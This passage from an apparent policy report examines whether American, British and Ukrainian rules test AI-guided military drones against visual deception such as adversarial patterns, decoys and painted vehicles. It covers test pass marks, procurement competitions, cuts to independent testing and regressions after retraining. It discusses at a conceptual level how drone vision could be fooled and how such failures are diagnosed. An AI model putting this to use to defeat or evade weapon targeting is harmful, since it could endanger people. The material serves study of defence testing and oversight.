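Several officials share responsibility for setting the pass mark. The service that wants the drone normally writes its requirements, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses the most important ones, called key performance parameters. For weapons, the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. Testers then judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Under Manual 5000.99, testers are to find the conditions in which a system can operate "at a stated likelihood of success", so someone has to state that likelihood first.

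The requirement could be that the drone stays at least 20 metres from the person in 90 per cent of flights under attack. If p is the required success rate, the number of flights without a single failure needed to demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence is the smallest n for which

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time takes 29 flights without a failure, or 46 if the testers allow one failure. Raising the required success rate to 99 per cent takes 299 flights without a failure. A service could fly far fewer tests by choosing a lower pass mark, and the published rules would not clearly prevent this.

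The choice of patterns matters as much as the number of flights. Twenty-nine successful flights against the same umbrella would show only that the drone could resist that umbrella. Testing its resistance to unknown patterns would require many different ones, preferably from more than one team. The result would still depend on how skilled those teams were, so a pass mark makes little sense unless the requirement also specifies the attacker's access, time and budget.

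### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the whole ministry. The first part of a JSP sets mandatory rules, and a second part normally gives guidance on how to follow them. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including weapons, unarmed surveillance drones and office software.

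The policy implements the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, which concern the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. The reliability principle requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the project team, which would struggle to show that its drone was robust if it had never tested it against deception.

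JSP 936 also makes particular people accountable. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its AI's compliance with the policy. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and projects with greater risks need approval at a higher level. The American directive reserves its highest approvals for weapons that select their own targets. Under the British policy, a semi-autonomous drone could also need approval from senior officials if its likely harm was serious enough.

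In military flying, named senior officers called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. That role gives them a strong reason to ask whether an umbrella could make a drone fly into somebody, but less reason to ask whether a painted roof could make a strike drone miss its target, because a miss that harms nobody endangers only the mission. Someone else has to take responsibility for that failure, usually the programme's owner or the commander who relies on the drone.

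The evidence has to cover the system's whole life, from planning and training data to testing, use and later changes. British defence projects also often need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a follow drone, the main claim might be that it will not come within 5 metres of a person even if someone deliberately misleads its camera. The evidence could include flights with unknown patterns, tests of an independent rangefinder and an analysis of what happens if the rangefinder fails.

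A safety case makes gaps easier to notice than a list of completed tests does. A reviewer who sees only evidence from ordinary flights can ask what supports the claim about deliberate deception. The FlyTrap results would also count against any claim that the size of a tracker's box is a safe measure of distance. But the rigor of a safety case depends on its main claim and its reviewer. If the team limits the claim to normal use, it can leave out the umbrella attack and still produce a convincing argument.

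JSP 936 treats security as part of dependability, but it does not prescribe a maximum failure rate or a closed-loop trial with an unknown adversarial pattern. A British project would have to propose the trial and justify its own pass mark to the people who accept the risk. The American manuals give testers a clearer basis for insisting that a drone be tested against an attack, but the British rules make it easier to identify who approved a drone without that test.

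## Fast purchase and frequent updates in the United States and Ukraine

Formal testing rules suit small drones less well than weapons that take years to develop, because the United States and Ukraine buy small drones by the tens of thousands and may change their software within weeks. The United States chooses its cheap strike drones in flying competitions, while Ukraine relies heavily on reports from the front. Neither country appears to have published a trial in which someone deliberately tried to deceive a drone's onboard vision.

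### Drones bought like ammunition

*Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 10 July, made small drones much easier for the US military to buy. It treats drones of up to about 25 kilograms as expendable, more like munitions than aeroplanes. A colonel may buy, test and train with them if the drones meet the legal limits on foreign parts and stay off the Department of Defense's networks. The armed services must exempt nearly all of them from airworthiness rules.

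Colonels may also test unarmed autonomous drones in controlled surroundings, in coordination with the base commander. A colonel could therefore arrange local flights to test whether an umbrella can draw in a drone that follows a target. But the memorandum doesn't require such a test, and under it, officials who buy drones are rated on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness.

It also speeds up software updates. Units are to log data daily so that engineers can retrain models overnight. New software can go onto drones within hours, once it has passed an automated cybersecurity check and a commander has approved it. A cybersecurity check looks for malicious or vulnerable code, so a detector that no longer recognises lorries in snow could still pass.

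Directive 3000.09 still requires changes to armed drones to be tested, because the memorandum doesn't repeal it. But flight tests can't keep up with nightly retraining. The hypothetical roof-pattern trial described earlier takes a week of flying, during which engineers could produce seven newer models. A more realistic plan would test every new model on stored images overnight and use flight tests only for occasional versions.

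The memorandum allows for tests of deception in one place, where it requires services that develop drones to also set up red teams to work out how to defeat the drones. These teams could easily try printed panels and decoys, but the memorandum lets the services choose their methods.

### The Gauntlet competitions

The Drone Dominance Program plans to spend $1.1 billion on more than 200,000 one-way attack drones. Each of its four main phases includes a competition called a Gauntlet, and the companies that do best receive orders.

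The first Gauntlet began at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 17 February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that about 100 military personnel flew the drones after two hours of training. They had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, then search for targets in an urban area. Evaluators recorded accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target, while the operators judged whether the drone was ready for battle. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the long-distance runs took place without jamming.

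A fibre-optic drone won with 99.3 points. Because its pilot can steer until impact, its score reveals very little about onboard vision.

The second phase was more demanding. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) asked companies for drones that could work in rain, wind, heat and darkness and withstand jamming and the loss of satellite navigation. Military pilots would fly the drones in scenarios that the companies did not fully know in advance. In the long-range scenarios, the pilots would have to identify and track the correct vehicles before attacking.

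These are good conditions for a test of deception, because a company can't prepare its software for a pattern it has never seen. But the mission requirements don't mention camouflage, decoys or adversarial patterns.

The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes separate lanes in which counter-drone systems challenged the competitors with electronic warfare and controlled live engagements. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 flights by 23 types of drone. All 11 types that flew the long-distance task reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres.

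| | First Gauntlet | Second Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Tasks | Stationary targets up to 10 km away, urban search | Find and strike from 15 km, or at close quarters |
| Darkness | Optional and unranked | Part of each run |
| Jamming and counter-drone systems | Not tested | Separate lanes |
| Deception of onboard vision | None reported | None reported |

The count for the first Gauntlet comes from Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. The second trial was much closer to combat. Some deception may have gone unreported, since a scenario that requires pilots to pick the correct vehicle could include a dummy.

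The programme's scores combine performance in the field, operators' opinions, and each company's supply chain and production. The programme publishes a leaderboard but keeps the scoring method private, so an outsider can't tell how many points, if any, a drone lost for locking on to the wrong object.

The flights also average only 81 for each type of drone, spread over every task. Under the earlier calculation, it would take 118 flights to show reliably that a pattern had raised the failure rate from 10 to 30 per cent. A Gauntlet could reveal a severe weakness in a target lock, but it would probably miss a moderate one.

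Target lock and automatic target recognition are optional, but the invitation suggests that they could help a drone perform better. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, Leo Burkardt, the army officer who presented the test plans to industry, describes flying by hand as the minimum. Companies therefore have good reason to add vision software that finds targets quickly, but much less reason to make it resist deception if nobody tries to deceive it during the trial.

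Burkardt's audience also discussed how hard it is to arrange realistic jamming. American test ranges need permission from civilian regulators to broadcast on many frequencies, and getting it takes time. Painting a lorry requires no such permission, so visual deception would be one of the easiest countermeasures to add. Its absence more likely reflects priorities. Burkardt said the programme was happy to accept a "60 percent solution" and work out the rest later.

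Later phases of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme could test whether drones resist deception. The third phase will have "tougher scenarios", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance’s ‘More Complex’ Phase 3*, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones. According to the invitation to the second phase, the third might provide a lasting test site with jamming and other counter-drone systems, where companies could improve their drones in weeks. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page for applicants, lists a software safety programme for armed drones among its documents. Safety programmes usually concentrate on accidents, such as a weapon arming itself too early, so a drone could pass such a check and still follow a decoy.

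### What an approved-drone list checks

The Pentagon's Blue List contains drones, components and software that any American military unit may buy and use. It is mainly meant to keep out parts from countries that Congress has barred, above all China, and equipment that could leak data or let an intruder in. A general or admiral can certify an American drone with a standard checklist after testing. For foreign parts and unfamiliar American systems with complex supply chains, the authorised agencies must reply within 14 days.

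Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers Aligned With Federal Push* reports that the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) has taken over the list from the Defense Innovation Unit. According to the DCMA, if a drone contains a part that is not on the list, only that part goes to a recognised assessor for closer review. This saves time because the assessor doesn't have to re-examine a familiar motor or radio.

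Drone Dominance has its own stricter rules, which also exclude batteries and motors from the barred countries. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* points out that a drone can therefore be legal for the military to buy but ineligible for the programme's future orders.

None of this requires anyone to examine the AI model. The Blue List can include software, so an assessor could in principle examine a detector, but the July 2025 memorandum describes checks on legal compliance, suppliers and cybersecurity. It doesn't require assessors to inspect a model's training images, measure its errors or try to fool it. A bill of materials shows who made the circuit board, but the board could be running a public detector that anyone can download and study.

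The list is also meant to collect user ratings, test results and lessons from training. These could eventually reveal that a tracker often loses its target, though the ratings may reveal little about how easily it can be deceived if no unit has tried to deceive it. The ratings would also need to include the software version, because with nightly retraining, a poor rating from June might refer to a model that nobody was using by July.

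### Fewer independent testers

About six weeks before the memorandum, Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks for the whole Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic use. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that staff fell from 94 to 46. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) instead counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

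Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that was not required by law and delayed the delivery of good weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former air force secretary, partly agreed. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) that the office was burdensome and had grown over the years, so some reduction might make sense. But he also said that it added value and that Congress trusted it.

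William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, replied that the people who build or manage a weapon may not tell you whether they tested it properly. Greg Zacharias, formerly the office's chief scientist, predicted that the office would fail at its mission, which included helping the services design trials that produce clear results without too many flights.

GAO (2026) later found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Staff there reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, and the office had closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. GAO warned that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops, but it didn't identify a case of this.

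The critics have the stronger case on deception of AI. A purchasing office may well duplicate an outside tester's check on range or speed, because buyers care about both, but it has little incentive to pay for a test attack that could delay its own programme. The loss of outside testing affects cheap drones mostly indirectly, because the testing office concentrated on large programmes. That office might never have examined a drone that costs a few thousand dollars, but its methods and manuals could have helped whoever tested the drone.

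In July 2026 the office also withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon feared that adversaries would use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected, arguing that the reports help get serious defects fixed.

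The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for adversarial patterns, because a report that gave the angle at which a tracker fails could help an enemy. That concern is a weaker reason to hide whether such a test took place.

The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives a new official much of the authority over small drones. This manager directs purchases, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests, decides when a drone is ready for mass production, and can halt deliveries. The power to halt deliveries could be very useful if a pattern were found to defeat a drone already in service, because one person could act at once. But the manager is also responsible for delivering drones quickly, which is a reason not to look for such a pattern.

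### Codification and combat trials in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a drone normally gets official approval through codification, in which the defence ministry gives it a stock number in NATO's cataloguing system and admits it to service. State agencies can then buy it with defence funds. A guidance module can be codified as part of a complete aircraft, as The Fourth Law's TFL-1 was in the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 FPV drone.

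Codification identifies a product and confirms that it broadly matches its maker's description. It doesn't measure how well the target lock works against decoys or paint, and a stock number doesn't show which version of a model is on board. Units also receive drones from volunteers or buy them with their own money, so a module can reach the front without codification.

The government programme Brave1 helps developers at an earlier stage. After military specialists review a proposal, Brave1 can offer grants, access to test ranges and help with codification. In July 2025 it opened a scheme for foreign manufacturers, who send their weapons to Ukraine, train soldiers online and receive reports from the front.

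Combat units are the most demanding testers in this system, and a maker whose module keeps missing targets will soon lose customers. Units can choose much of their own equipment. They earn points for hits they confirm on video and spend them on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market.

The points give makers a quick and fairly reliable signal of what soldiers want. They also skew the video record, because a unit earns nothing for uploading a miss. Suppose a brigade hits 70 of 100 plain lorries and 10 of 40 striped ones. If it uploads only the hits, striped lorries make up one-eighth of the vehicles in its videos but more than a quarter of its targets. A developer who trained a model on those videos would have too few examples of the lorries that were hardest to hit.

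### From footage to a retrained model

Ukraine has a large amount of other footage to use. Crews stream video to command posts, where software can record it. The founder of one such system, OCHI, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews. People then pick out useful frames and draw boxes around the vehicles. Developers add the labelled frames to their training images, retrain the model and load it onto the next drones.

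In January 2026 Brave1 opened its Dataroom, a secure environment where developers can use software from the American company Palantir to train and test models on military data. The first collections showed aerial targets such as Shahed drones, so they were more useful for interceptors than for drones that attack vehicles.

Training a network mainly on new images can make it less accurate on older ones, because the adjustments that improve its results on the new images can overwrite parameters it needs for the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a detector retrained in summer on striped lorries might get worse at finding white-painted lorries in snow, and nobody would notice until winter.

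An average score can hide the loss. The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 stored images of lorries, 50 of them in snow.

| Images | Old model finds | New model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in snow | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| 950 others | 855 (90%) | 893 (94%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 923 (92%) |

The new model has a better overall score, but it misses four times as many lorries in snow. Engineers can catch this with a regression test, which runs each new version on a fixed set of old cases and scores each group of images separately. They would release the update only if it did not perform much worse on any important group, or they would keep the old model for winter.

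In Ukraine, the maker seems to do most of this checking. The defence ministry's separate collection of test images, which CSIS described, would allow an independent check, but no published rule appears to require every update to pass one. In the United States, the July 2025 memorandum gives the final decision on an update to a commander, who may have no way of knowing that the update has made the model worse in snow. Under the formal manuals, test plans should explain which tests are repeated after retraining, but the memorandum doesn't mention that step.

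The two countries also report failures differently. Ukrainian crews can often contact a manufacturer's engineers directly, which is fast but leaves a scattered record. American operators gave structured feedback during the Gauntlets, and the Blue List is supposed to collect user ratings. The new drone manager must brief the deputy secretary on test outcomes every quarter. Neither country has a public register of perception failures. Even a classified register would have limited use unless each entry identified the model version and linked to the video.

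### Working out why a drone missed

Combat has a great advantage over a test range because the enemy supplies the countermeasures. Ukrainian crews can film Russia's latest camouflage in real light and dust as soon as it appears, without having to convince a test planner that the threat is realistic. They can also find out within days whether a fix works. According to Burkardt, battlefield feedback changes drone requirements about every 45 days, faster than a conventional test programme could respond.

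But combat reveals only the deception that the enemy has already tried. An army with a pattern that could defeat a common target lock might save it for a major attack. And when deception works, the evidence is usually lost with the drone. Suppose deception causes 5 per cent of misses, and a second drone films one miss in ten. Out of 1,000 misses, deception would cause 50, and only about five of those would be on film, among about 95 filmed misses with other causes.

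Those causes can look much the same from the ground. For example, a drone might lock on to a striped lorry in light fog, then hit an empty field after the pilot's screen fills with static. Jamming could explain the static but not necessarily the miss, because a target lock reads the camera directly and the onboard software may have had a clear picture throughout. To find the cause, engineers would need the video from the drone itself, the strength of the radio link and the position of the tracker's box in each frame.

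| Evidence | Jamming | Fog | Deceptive paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Fails before the drone goes off course | May be normal | May be normal |
| Onboard picture | Clear | Low contrast everywhere | Clear |
| Plain lorries nearby | Recognised | Also missed | Recognised |
| Replay with stripes edited out | No change | Little change | Lorry recognised again |

The replay is the most informative part. Suppose the last six seconds of onboard video contain 180 frames, and the recognition software detects the lorry in 27 of them, or 15 per cent. An engineer replaces the stripes with plain green in every frame and runs the same software again, and it detects the lorry in 153 frames, or 85 per cent. As a control, the engineer leaves the stripes in place and recolours an equally large patch of road, and the software detects the lorry in only 29 frames. The paint is then by far the most likely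 reason the software missed the lorry, because removing the stripes would have made little difference if fog had been the cause.

The 180 frames of the lorry are nearly identical, so they count as one case. The replay also can't show where the drone would have flown if the software had recognised the lorry, because it isn't a closed-loop test. Only new flights past plain and striped lorries could show this.

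Getting the video is the harder problem. It can come from practice flights without explosives or from drones that return to base, such as the reusable bombers that the Drone Dominance Program added in 2026. The programme also prefers ground equipment that outputs video and flight data in real time, but this equipment receives nothing after the link fails, which is when a target lock matters most. A strongly protected memory chip might survive the impact, but it would probably land on the enemy's side of the front, and an unencrypted recording would show the enemy what had fooled the drone.
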